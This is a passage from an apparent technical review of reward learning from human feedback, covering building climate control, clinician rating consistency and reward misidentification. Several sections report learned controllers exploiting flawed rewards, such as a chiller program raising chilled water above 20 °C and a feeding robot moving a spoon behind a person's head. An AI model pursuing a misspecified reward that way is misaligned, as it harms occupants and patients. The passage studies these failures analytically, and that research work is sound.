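Asking people directly avoids having to interpret silence. In *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Shi and Jones (2025) ask the occupant once a day whether that day was better than the one before. They use the answers to tune two settings of an MPC, much as an engineer's comparisons can be used to tune a reactor controller. The settings are the minimum daytime temperature, between 20 and 26 °C, and a price threshold above which the controller lets that minimum fall back to 20 °C.

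After each answer, the software uses the usual preference formula to find utility functions that fit the answers reasonably well. A utility function gives the occupant's satisfaction for each combination of settings and outdoor temperature. Outdoor temperature is included because the weather affects both the heating bill and what feels comfortable. The software then picks the next day's settings that could bring the largest improvement under any of these functions.

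Wang and colleagues tested the method for two simulated months in a commercial building with two artificial occupants. The first occupant's preferences depended only on cost, and the method cut its heating cost by up to 18.6 per cent compared with a standard controller. An energy meter could have provided the same answers, and the best settings were the ones that heat least. The second occupant's preferences depended only on comfort, and the method improved its utility by up to 23 per cent.

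The second figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined comfort. They measured discomfort as the sum of two parts. The first is a standard estimate of the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied at a given indoor temperature. The second is

100 · (average indoor temperature − average outdoor temperature − 20)²

The researchers included this part because people dress more warmly in cold weather and therefore tolerate cooler rooms. But it implies that the occupant wants 25 °C indoors when it is 5 °C outside, and 15 °C indoors when it is −5 °C outside. Missing the target by one degree adds 100 points, as much as the first part can contribute. The artificial occupant's answers therefore depend mostly on the outdoor temperature. The new method takes that temperature into account, while an older method in the comparison ignores it and did worse than the standard controller in several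 of its eight runs. The comparison is good evidence that the new method can learn a rule that varies with the weather, but little evidence about real comfort.

Neither occupant weighed warmth against money, although that is the judgement a designer most needs a person to make. The method could in principle capture it by having someone who both lives in the building and pays the bill compare whole days, including what they cost, without having to say how much weight each should get.

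Real answers would also vary for reasons the software cannot observe. The same person may want a different temperature after cycling to work, sleeping badly or putting on a thicker jumper. If such changes are unrelated to the settings, they average out over many comparisons, but two months provide only about sixty. Factors the software can measure, such as the weather, are easier to handle because the model can include them.

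Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, note that preferences change over time and depend on how the options are presented. They warn that people know little about how a system responds, so a controller that simply follows their preferences can become unstable. Someone who comes home to a cold house with floor heating might keep asking for more warmth when the floor has already stored too much heat. The researchers prove that their controller stays stable under certain assumptions, but in a simulation it overshot more when the system responded slowly.

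### Real votes in an occupied building

Researchers can use real occupants instead of simulating them. *Comparative Field Deployment* describes month-long trials of two controllers in an occupied house in Indiana. In *Occupant-Feedback-Integrated Model Predictive Control for Air Conditioning*, Sreenivasan, Yang and colleagues (2025) let people vote on the temperature in 850 square metres of a commercial building in Singapore. Occupants of its 11 zones scanned a code with their phones and chose "Too cold", "OK" or "Too hot".

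The building's model predictive controller minimises a weighted sum of the energy used for cooling and the squared difference between the Predicted Mean Vote (PMV) and a target. PMV is a standard formula that predicts how a large group of people would rate the warmth of a room, with 0 meaning neutral. Every 18 minutes the software counts the votes in each zone. If at least a fifth of the zone's estimated occupants have voted, it lowers the target by 0.2 when the "Too hot" votes are more than double the "Too cold" votes, and raises it by 0.2 when the reverse is true. The target stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

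In a zone with 20 people, three votes therefore change nothing. If five people vote "Too hot" and two vote "Too cold", the software cools the room, but if only four vote "Too hot", it does nothing, because four is not more than double two. The rule protects the zone from a single insistent voter, but in the five-to-two case it makes the two cold people colder. No temperature would suit all seven, and a majority vote doesn't measure how uncomfortable each of them is. Summing everyone's discomfort would give more weight to a few very uncomfortable people, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

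Most complaints were about heat and came around midday, but the average target stayed close to 0. The researchers take this as support for the PMV formula, though the limits of ±0.5 would have kept the average fairly close to 0 anyway. The controller moved the temperature in the requested direction in 82.4 per cent of cases, which is a useful check of the control system but doesn't show whether the voters felt better afterwards.

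Sreenivasan and colleagues also report about 12 per cent lower energy use on days with feedback than on similar days without it. They defined a feedback day as one on which at least one person complained of heat or cold, so the comparison doesn't show how much energy the voting system itself saved. The result is also odd, since most complaints asked for more cooling, which normally takes more energy. They matched the days by carbon dioxide level, outdoor temperature and sunshine, but carbon dioxide was still slightly lower on feedback days, and they acknowledge that fewer people may have been in the building on those days.

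In Singapore, votes moved a target by a fixed rule but did not change the weights that engineers had set on comfort and energy. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, came closer to learning a reward from real votes. They used an existing dataset from people who wore sensors during everyday life and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. They trained a separate model for each person to predict these votes from heart rate, skin temperature and the weather. A program then learned to choose temperature changes that the model predicted the person would find comfortable, with a penalty for unnecessary or unstable changes.

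Separate models make sense because people differ so much, and a heart-rate or skin sensor may pick up some of what changes from day to day. The researchers also tested the models on the last fifth of each person's votes, so a model that could not cope with changing preferences would do badly. But nobody felt the temperature changes that the program chose. The dataset doesn't include indoor temperatures, so the program acted on a rough substitute. The prediction model supplied both the reward and the estimate of comfort, so a policy that exploited the model's errors would have scored well.

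### From operators' warnings to penalties

Occupants cannot tell when a controller is wearing out a compressor. In *Development of the Reward Function to support Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Landry, McArthur and colleagues used operators' knowledge to write a reward for a heat recovery chiller, which moves heat from a building's cooling system to its heating system and can save both electricity and gas. The chiller they studied serves a 6,000-square-metre university laboratory building. The program would adjust two water temperatures by about half a degree at a time.

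The operators warned that nothing is saved while both compressors are off, and that heat can then leak out of the main heating loop. They also said that switching repeatedly from two compressors to none strains the machine. Measurements showed this happening when one of the water temperatures was set too low. The engineers turned the warnings into a table of rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
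| Savings rise | Positive |
| Savings stay the same | None |
| Savings fall | Negative |
| One compressor was running and now none is | Large negative |
| Two compressors were running and now none is | Very large negative |

The published formula is simpler:

R = ε · ρ · S + (S − previous S)

S is the current saving in dollars per hour, ρ is 0 if no compressor is running and 1 otherwise, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. The formula includes no separate penalty for stopping the compressors. Suppose that S is 4 while the machine runs, ε is 0.1, and the compressors stop for one step. The program gets −4 when they stop and +4.4 when they restart, a total of 0.4. If they had kept running, it would have got 0.8. The stop therefore lowers the total by only 0.4, whether it involved one compressor or two, so the formula alone hardly reflects the operators' warning. The extra penalties in the table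 do, but the paper gives no numbers for "large" and "very large". Someone still had to decide how many dollars of savings would justify a compressor stop.

The operators in this study supplied rules and never rated a decision. Rules work well for faults that operators can describe in advance, but are less useful for judgements they make only when they see a particular case, such as whether a noisy but efficient setting is acceptable during an exam.

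Landry and colleagues planned to install the program in early spring 2022, but no report of the outcome seems to have appeared. A later study by two of the researchers suggests why installation is risky. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Minimize Reinforcement Learning Risks in Energy Optimization*, Genkin and McArthur (2023) tested a similar program on emulated apartment towers, rewarding it for improving chiller efficiency. In one test, the program raised the chilled water from 7.3 °C to over 20 °C, which in effect turned off the cooling. Its early period of nearly random actions lasted almost three weeks. Training it first on another building's data nearly eliminated this period and kept the water close to its original temperature.

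Genkin and McArthur attribute the problem, which an operator would have noticed within a day, to exploration. But the reward also had no comfort term, so it didn't directly penalize the program for letting the building get hot.

Toronto Metropolitan University's *Optimizing energy use with digital twins* (2025) describes more recent work by McArthur that leaves more of the decision to people. At a hospital in British Columbia, the team tested chiller and cooling tower settings on a virtual copy of the system, and the hospital then ran the chosen settings for six hours a day before adopting them permanently. McArthur says the settings cut cooling energy use by about 22 per cent. The article doesn't mention the 2022 program.

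None of these building studies asked operators to score or compare a controller's decisions. But Landry and colleagues note that operators routinely change setpoints from experience. Each change is a judgement on the setting it replaces, so a log of changes could serve as a set of ratings if the operators also recorded their reasons. Without those reasons, a program could not distinguish a change that protected a compressor from one that placated a tenant. Collecting a log for a new controller also requires operators who are willing to run it. Goldfeder (2025) warns in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* that they may hesitate if its decisions are hard to understand.

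### Comfort as a cost or as a limit

Even perfect votes would not determine how much energy to use for comfort. Designers usually settle this by trial and error. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) report in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* that Togashi reviewed 79 studies of reinforcement learning for heating and cooling and found 68 reward structures whose weights designers had chosen this way. Designers can avoid choosing weights by treating comfort as a limit, so that the controller uses as little energy as possible while keeping the temperature within a fixed band.

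In November 2026, Liebeskind and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. They tried an MPC and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. When comfort was a cost, the reward was the usual weighted sum of energy and discomfort, and they tried twelve values of the weight w from 0.02 to 2. The table gives averages for three two-week periods, with w = 2 for the controllers that treat comfort as a cost. A degree-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour.

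| Controller | Comfort as | Electricity (kWh per square metre) | Degree-hours outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | Setpoint just above the band's lower edge | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Cost | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC | Limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Cost | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC | Limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Cost | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG | Limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |

When comfort was a limit rather than a cost, the MPC used 7 per cent more electricity and the learning algorithms about 30 per cent more, while discomfort fell by 11 to 43 per cent. When comfort was a cost, the three algorithms' energy use differed by at most 2 per cent at the largest weight. How the designer expressed the goal therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

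The limit did not remove the weight w either. To enforce the limit, the learning program keeps raising w as long as it predicts any discomfort. But a period can begin with the house already outside the band, and the house has no cooling, so some discomfort is unavoidable. In all ten training runs, w rose to the maximum of 100 that the researchers had set.

In this house of 192 square metres, a weight of 1 means that avoiding one degree-hour of discomfort is worth 4 kilowatt-hours. Most of the trade-off occurs at weights between about 0.05 and 0.4, or 0.2 to 1.6 kilowatt-hours per degree-hour. At the lowest weights, the best policy is not to heat at all, which leaves the house about 7 degrees outside the band on average. At a weight of 100, avoiding one degree-hour is worth 400 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as the heat pump uses in two weeks, which few owners would agree to and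 few tenants would demand.

A strict limit makes sense for a temperature that could burst a pipe or endanger a frail resident. For ordinary comfort, a strict limit gives the occupants' wishes almost absolute priority over the energy bill, and it makes the width of the temperature band very important. The researchers in this study chose the width at random, but occupants' votes could help set it.

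Liebeskind and colleagues also discuss a compromise that lets the controller exceed the band by a fixed number of degree-hours. The program can then find the weight that just meets this allowance. They cite a system by Shi and Jones that lets users set such an allowance. An owner and a tenant could probably agree on ten degree-hours a fortnight more easily than on a weight of 0.4.

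## How consistently experts rate the same decisions

If two experts would rate the same treatment differently, or one expert would rate it differently a month later, a reward learned from their ratings depends on whom the researchers asked and when. Most of the sepsis, reactor and building studies collected each rating only once, so the best evidence on consistency comes from research in which several doctors judged the same patients, usually for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning.

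### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two raters agree can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Two doctors who each call 90 per cent of treatments acceptable, picking them at random, will agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share that chance alone would produce.

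A Dutch hospital provides a worked example. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, asked a committee of specialists to re-examine the records of 50 patients who had died. The committee had reviewed the same records some years before, but could not look up its earlier conclusions. Each time it decided whether the patient's care had caused harm:

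| | Second review: no harm | Second review: harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review: no harm | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| First review: harm | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The committee reached the same judgement in both reviews for 41 of the 50 records, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.82. It found harm in 50 per cent of records the first time and 56 per cent the second, so chance would produce agreement in 0.50 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.44 = 0.50 of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

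Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales and counts close ratings as partial agreement. In its usual quadratic form, a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

Klein and colleagues could also separate disagreement between doctors from a doctor's disagreement with themselves. One specialist studied each record and presented it to the rest of the committee. In 31 cases the same specialist did so both times, and in 19 a different one took over. On whether harm had occurred, this made little difference (kappa was 0.61 and 0.66). But the committee also judged whether the harm was preventable. With the same presenter, it reached the same verdict in 10 of 12 cases, a kappa of 0.64. With a different presenter it did so in 5 of 11, a kappa of 0.03. (The paper prints 57 per cent agreement for the first group,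 but its own tables imply 10 of 12.)

These are very small numbers, and some presenters may have remembered their cases. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if each doctor has a fairly stable idea of what counts as preventable and those ideas differ between doctors. This matters for reward learning because more ratings from one doctor tend to average out random errors and give a more precise estimate of that doctor's view, but they don't remove stable differences between doctors.

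In the British part of *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016), 22 senior doctors rated how preventable 191 deaths were on a five-point scale, after a day and a half of training. Only 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the cases. Another 14 per cent arose because some reviewers were harsher than others. The remaining 58 per cent came from momentary inconsistency and disagreements about particular cases, which the study could not separate because no reviewer rated the same record twice. The share that came from differences between cases is the reliability of a single review, also called the intraclass correlation. It was 0.27 in the British part and 0.23 in the American part.

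Reliability can be low even when raters usually agree. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, the reliability of a single reviewer was only 0.14, yet 80 per cent of the 1,920 ratings were 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. When nearly all cases are alike, raters have few real differences to detect, and a few disputed cases can largely determine the statistic. The same would happen if researchers asked clinicians to rate sepsis treatment decisions that were mostly routine.

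### Eleven consultants and sixty cases

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses the ratings closest to what a sepsis reward would need. Eleven intensive care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each graded the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each case consisted of six numbers from a single hour: two vasopressor doses, the oxygen fraction in the patient's air supply, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants were judging how ill the patient was, which is probably easier than judging whether a dose was right.

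Fleiss' kappa was 0.383, conventionally called "fair" agreement. The figure appears only in the paper's abstract, which doesn't make clear whether it measures agreement among the consultants or among models trained on their grades.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's 60 grades and had all 11 models grade 2,600 cases from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for the patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died.

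These figures measure agreement between the models, not between the consultants themselves. With so few examples, a model can turn a small difference between two consultants into a large one when it grades patients unlike the original 60. The consultants had also given few E grades, so the models had few examples to learn from for dying patients. In a second test, the researchers averaged each model's grades over the patient's last five hours and grouped them more leniently. Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.294 for discharge and 0.579 for death. The models agreed more about death than discharge in both tests, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the method.

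Some of the disagreement was clearly systematic. A model could reproduce the grading of consultants C2 and C8 well, but C2 gave the middle grade to 2 of the 60 cases and C8 gave it to 22. C2 used E six times and C8 once. The models also suggest that, when awarding an A, C2 relied most on the oxygen fraction and a third consultant, C4, relied most on noradrenaline.

Taking the majority grade for each case, a common way to settle such differences, worked badly here. A model trained on the majority grades of all 11 consultants classified 25.4 per cent of the Bern cases correctly, where the correct grade was A before a discharge and E before a death. The researchers then kept only consultants whose grades were "learnable", meaning that a model trained on some of a consultant's grades could predict more than 70 per cent of the rest. A model trained on this smaller group's majority grades classified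 43.8 per cent correctly, better than almost every individual consultant's model.

Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that including poorly learnable grades makes the majority vote worse. That may be so, but the majority grade can be hard to learn even if every consultant is perfectly consistent. If some consultants grade mainly by oxygen and others mainly by noradrenaline, the majority may follow oxygen in one case and noradrenaline in the next, and 60 cases are too few to learn such a mixture. Voting probably also removes extreme grades, because an E survives only if enough consultants choose it for the same patient, and this test accepted only A and E. In preference learning, a split vote instead shrinks the difference between the fitted totals.

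The jump from 25.4 to 43.8 per cent makes the case for selecting learnable experts look stronger than it is. A model that gave every patient an A would have scored 50 per cent. Across the 11 consultants, learnability correlated with accuracy in Bern at 0.51 in the main test but at −0.51 in the more lenient five-hour test. Learnability also measures consistency rather than competence, so a consultant who gave every patient a C would be perfectly learnable.

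### Why the CN-PR clinicians agreed so well

The three clinicians who checked the scores behind CN-PR, the sepsis reward learned from discharge summaries, had an average weighted kappa of 0.917. Between a clinician and the language model, it was 0.910. Although both values are much higher than Glasgow's 0.383, the two statistics are not comparable.

Tan and colleagues report that two clinicians gave a summary exactly the same score 73.6 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 99.8 per cent of the time. Weighted kappa hardly penalises a one-point difference. Unweighted kappa cannot exceed the share of exact agreement, so it must be below 0.74 for these clinicians. It would be 0.59 if chance alone would produce agreement in 35 per cent of cases. The Glasgow figure would probably rise if weighted, because many of the consultants' disagreements may have been between neighbouring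 grades.

The scale itself also makes agreement easy, because only patients who died get a 1 or a 2, and a discharge summary nearly always makes clear who died. Suppose that 15 per cent of patients die, as in the full dataset, and that two raters agree only on who died. Each rater independently gives patients who died a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, and gives survivors a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 10, 45 and 45 per cent. The two raters would give the same score in only 43 per cent of cases, and their unweighted kappa would be 0.17. Their weighted kappa would still be 0.72, because nearly all the large differences on this scale are between patients who died and patients who survived.

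The real clinicians agreed more closely than these imaginary ones, so they must have agreed about more than survival. But the same study contains a rough test of how much the survival anchor helped. The clinicians also scored how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment, which survival doesn't settle. On this relevance scale, their weighted kappa was 0.684, and they gave the same score 51.8 per cent of the time. Relevance may be harder to score for other reasons, such as vaguer wording, so the missing anchor may not explain the whole drop in agreement.

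The most useful figure would be the clinicians' kappa for survivors alone, which could be a good deal lower than 0.917.

### When raters know how the case ended

The CN-PR clinicians knew the outcome of every stay they scored. Knowing the outcome can raise agreement but make the ratings worse because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result was partly luck.

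*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) reports the classic medical experiment on whether a patient's outcome changes how doctors rate the same care. The researchers took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

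That design can't show whether bad outcomes make raters too harsh or good ones make them too lenient. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a version with no outcome. They randomly assigned versions to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly in emergency medicine. The table covers three of the four cases and gives the share of doctors who called the care adequate in each.

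| Case, with the quality of care it was meant to show | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome led doctors to condemn care that most of them would otherwise have accepted. Some doctors excused the care in the chest pain case because the outcome was good, though almost none would otherwise have accepted it. The outcome made no significant difference in the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care. The bias therefore seems strongest when the quality of care is debatable, which is also when a designer most needs an expert's opinion.

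Asking raters to concentrate on the reasoning probably won't stop the outcome from biasing their ratings. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to score trainee doctors' decisions in six written cases. The supervisors gave identical reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not (the Dutch pass mark is 6). About 97 per cent of their written comments concerned the diagnostic process, yet their marks did not change significantly when they scored again after writing those comments. In earlier experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people let the outcome influence their judgement of a decision even though they felt they shouldn't.

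Kappa cannot detect whether raters are judging decisions by their outcomes. If every rater marks down the treatment of patients who died, the raters agree more. The practical answer is to hide the outcome from them, as AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency, recommends for reviews of diagnostic mistakes. Hiding the outcome isn't enough to produce agreement, though. The Glasgow consultants saw only a single hour of data and still disagreed.

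### Agreement after AI advice

Another way to make experts agree is to show them all the same recommendation. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, asked nine doctors to choose a new radiation dose halfway through treatment for each of eight lung cancer patients. Eight doctors did the same for nine liver cancer patients. Each doctor chose first without help, then again after seeing the dose recommended by a program trained with reinforcement learning and its predictions of tumour control and side effects.

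The doctors changed 57 per cent of the lung cancer decisions and 47 per cent of the liver cancer decisions, usually towards the recommendation. The reliability of a single doctor's choice rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. Those gains are uncertain; for lung cancer, the 95 per cent interval ran from about 0 to 0.43 before the advice and from 0.04 to 0.58 after it. The doctors always decided first without the advice and then with it, so looking at the patient a second time may also have contributed.

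Even a large and certain gain in agreement would not show that the decisions were better, because doctors who all copied the program would agree perfectly however bad its advice was. The researchers could not tell from the records which dose was right, so they scored each changed decision by the program's own prediction of the chance of controlling the tumour without side effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer, and the median change for lung cancer was slightly negative.

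One doctor who kept every lung decision unchanged said that several high-quality trials had found no benefit from raising the dose. Keeping those decisions lowered the agreement statistic, but it may have been the best-supported judgement in the study. A convincing test of quality would need evidence from outside the program, or would need to include deliberately bad recommendations to see whether doctors converged on those too.

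If experts can see a policy's recommendation when they rate treatments, their ratings may shift towards the policy, and a reward learned from those ratings will then seem to confirm it. Experts can avoid this by rating treatments before they see any advice. This isn't possible with overrides, because a clinician can override a recommendation only after seeing it.

### What one rater cannot show

In process control, the penicillin study, the GLISp tests and the controller-tuning study by Coutinho and colleagues each relied on one person's judgement, so they don't measure how much plant operators or engineers differ. Two experienced operators might well disagree, for example, about how close to the biomass limit a reactor should run.

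If a learned reward correctly predicts one expert's remaining answers, that expert followed some pattern, but colleagues might not follow the same one. If the Glasgow researchers had recruited only C2, or only C8, their model would have reproduced that expert's answers well, and they would have had no sign that another consultant's answers would produce a different model.

A single set of answers also doesn't show how consistent the expert is. In the robot study by De Witte and colleagues, the expert sometimes preferred the push that scored worse under the adjusted formula. Showing the expert some of those pairs again would help determine whether the expert was inconsistent or the formula was incomplete. If the expert gave the same answer each time, an incomplete formula would be the more likely explanation.

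Comparisons allow a partial check of consistency even when no pair is repeated. An expert who prefers run A to run B, B to C, and C to A cannot be following any fixed ranking. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. If the researchers in the penicillin study picked their 2,133 pairs at random from all possible pairs, the dataset should contain about 300 triples in which all three pairs were compared. Only triples that the expert judged without the automatic rules would be informative, and even finding no cycles would not rule out a stable personal bias.

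### Repeats, panels, separate models and clearer scales

Measuring a rater's own noise takes little extra work, because it only requires repeating a few items. Christiano and colleagues simply assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. If that is right, a rater who sees the same clear-cut pair twice should give the same answer about 90 per cent of the time, so a few dozen repeats would be enough for a rough check. The Dutch committee's second reading shows that doctors can rate the same cases twice using full medical records. Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to include repeats in later work so that they can exclude inconsistent experts, though repeats do not make the remaining experts more consistent.

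Averaging several raters does reduce it. If a single rating has reliability R, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With the British reviewers' reliability of 0.27 for a single review, the formula gives 0.53 for the average of three reviews and 0.80 for the average of 11. The cancer study matches the formula, since averaging the ratings of nine unassisted doctors gave 0.50 for the lung patients. Few projects could afford to have 11 clinicians rate every treatment sequence, and averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share, such as outcome bias. Discussion between reviewers may improve agreement only slightly. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which discussion between pairs of reviewers raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40.

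A statistical alternative is to fit one reward for everybody but give each rater j a trust parameter β_j:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + e^−β_j(G(σ¹) − G(σ²)))

If the first segment's total is 1 point higher, a rater with a β of 2 should prefer it 88 per cent of the time. A rater with a β of 0 is guessing, so the program learns nothing from their answers. A rater with a β of −1 should prefer it only 27 per cent of the time, so the program can learn from them by reversing their answers. The title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on preference-based learning from several experts, names these three cases.

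This approach suits a panel that shares a goal but varies in care or skill. It could do harm where competent experts want different things, because the program would treat a consistent minority as unreliable, or even reverse that minority's answers. Fitting a separate model to each rater preserves such differences. The 11 Glasgow models, for example, revealed a contrast between C2 and C8 that a majority vote would have hidden. But each model predicted only 50 to 77 per cent of its consultant's remaining grades, so 60 ratings per person were too few for some of them. Someone would also still have to choose between the models, and statistics alone can't settle that choice if the experts have different aims.

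Clearer scales are the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Klein and colleagues blame the poor agreement about preventability on the lack of a precise definition. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* lists a day of training, written guidance and a structured form among the measures that earlier research had found to improve reliability. Under a 2026 reporting standard, *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, researchers should describe how they checked the quality of reviews, for example by monitoring reviewers and giving them feedback. The British reviewers had both training and a structured form, but their reliability was still 0.27. Offering them a scale from 0 to 100 instead of five categories made no difference.

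The detailed instructions for the CN-PR scale probably contributed to the high agreement, but nobody has compared the scale with a vaguer one. Such instructions can also produce agreement by specifying the rating instead of leaving it to the expert's judgment. A fair test would have the same clinicians rate treatments with a vague version of a scale and then a detailed one, without seeing the patients' outcomes, and check whether they agree more on the treatments they had disputed under the vague version.

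## Objectives that the ratings do not reveal

Experts can answer every question carefully and consistently and still leave out part of what they want. An expert may have an unstated aim, such as the penicillin expert's preference for high biomass. An expert may also use information missing from the data. For example, an intensive care doctor sees mottled skin and hears what the family wants, but CN-PR's inputs include neither. Experts may also have different aims, but the researchers pool the ratings as if one person had given them all.

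*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the learned reward. Missing information and differences between raters both fit this definition. An unstated aim may not, because fitting can recover it if the program has the relevant measurements. The penicillin reward had biomass as an input, so it could learn the expert's preference. But this works only if the rated examples distinguish that aim from every other explanation of the ratings.

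### Different rewards, identical ratings

Suppose that office workers compare winter days and dislike the ones when the rooms are warmest. Heating dries the air, and in this building every degree above 22 °C lowers the relative humidity by 2 points from 40 per cent. Two rewards then fit the votes equally well:

r₁ = −(degrees above 22 °C)

r₂ = −(points of humidity below 40) / 2

On a day at 25 °C the humidity is 34 per cent, and both rewards, r₁ and r₂, are −3. If the owner then installs a humidifier that holds the humidity at 40 per cent, r₁ at 25 °C is still −3 but r₂ is 0. A controller trained on r₁ would turn the heating down, while one trained on r₂ would gain no reward by doing so. More votes on the winter days before the humidifier was installed could not have shown which reward was right, because the two rewards were the same on all those days.

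Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of the reward each kind of data leaves undetermined. They assume unlimited data and raters who follow the preference formula exactly. If the raters compare segments of every length, down to single steps, their answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. If they compare only whole trajectories, their answers leave two things undetermined. One is any added term of the harmless form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), with Φ equal for all starting states. The other is the reward for situations that never arise in that environment, such as a warm, humid office before the humidifier was installed.

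The ambiguity is mostly harmless while the policy stays in the environment where the raters' examples came from. Once the environment changes, nothing guarantees that the learned reward is right. This is a concern when engineers fit a reactor reward in a simulator and then use it on a real tank.

Raters who never make mistakes reveal less than raters who sometimes do. Under the preference formula, the share of "wrong" answers shows how far apart two totals are, whereas answers without mistakes show only their order. Suppose that clinicians always rank full recovery above partial recovery, and partial recovery above death. Values of 10, 6 and 0 fit these answers, and so do 10, 4 and 0. A cautious treatment always leads to partial recovery, and a risky one leads to full recovery or death with equal probability. The risky treatment is worth 5 on average under both sets of values. The cautious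 one is worth 6 under the first set and 4 under the second, so the better treatment depends on which set is correct.

Researchers could settle this case by asking clinicians to compare the treatments based on the odds of their outcomes, instead of comparing single outcomes. In general, though, the size of a difference in a learned reward is less reliable than its sign, because people are unlikely to make mistakes in exactly the pattern the formula assumes.

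Real datasets are also finite, which makes the problem worse. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward for each of three simulated robot tasks to about 52,000 preferences generated by a formula, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | New preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
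|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every training example. Moving further in that direction therefore nearly always brought the spoon closer to the mouth, and the learned reward increased with movement in that direction instead of with closeness to the mouth. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed behaviour a higher total than the successful one, so the failures came from the reward and not from the policy search.

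Irrelevant inputs contributed to the problem. When Tien and colleagues removed the measurements that didn't affect the true reward, the reaching policy improved greatly. A sepsis reward with 48 measurements has many chances to go wrong in the same way. Conservative Q-learning gives some protection against untried doses, but it can't correct a wrong reward for doses that doctors tried.

### Pooling people who want different things

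Suppose the occupants of a building vote between two setpoints, A and B. For 60 per cent of them, A is better by 1 point on some common scale of comfort. For the other 40 per cent, A is worse by 5 points. If everyone votes for what suits them, A wins by 60 to 40, and the fitted reward favours A. But the average effect of choosing A is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so B is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college advice chatbot stops mentioning a grant for poor students because most of its users are well off and find the information useless.

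They also prove that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard fitting ranks the options in such votes by their Borda count, the average share of votes that an option wins against the others. This is majority rule when there are only two options, but when there are more, how two options rank against each other can depend on which others are on the list.

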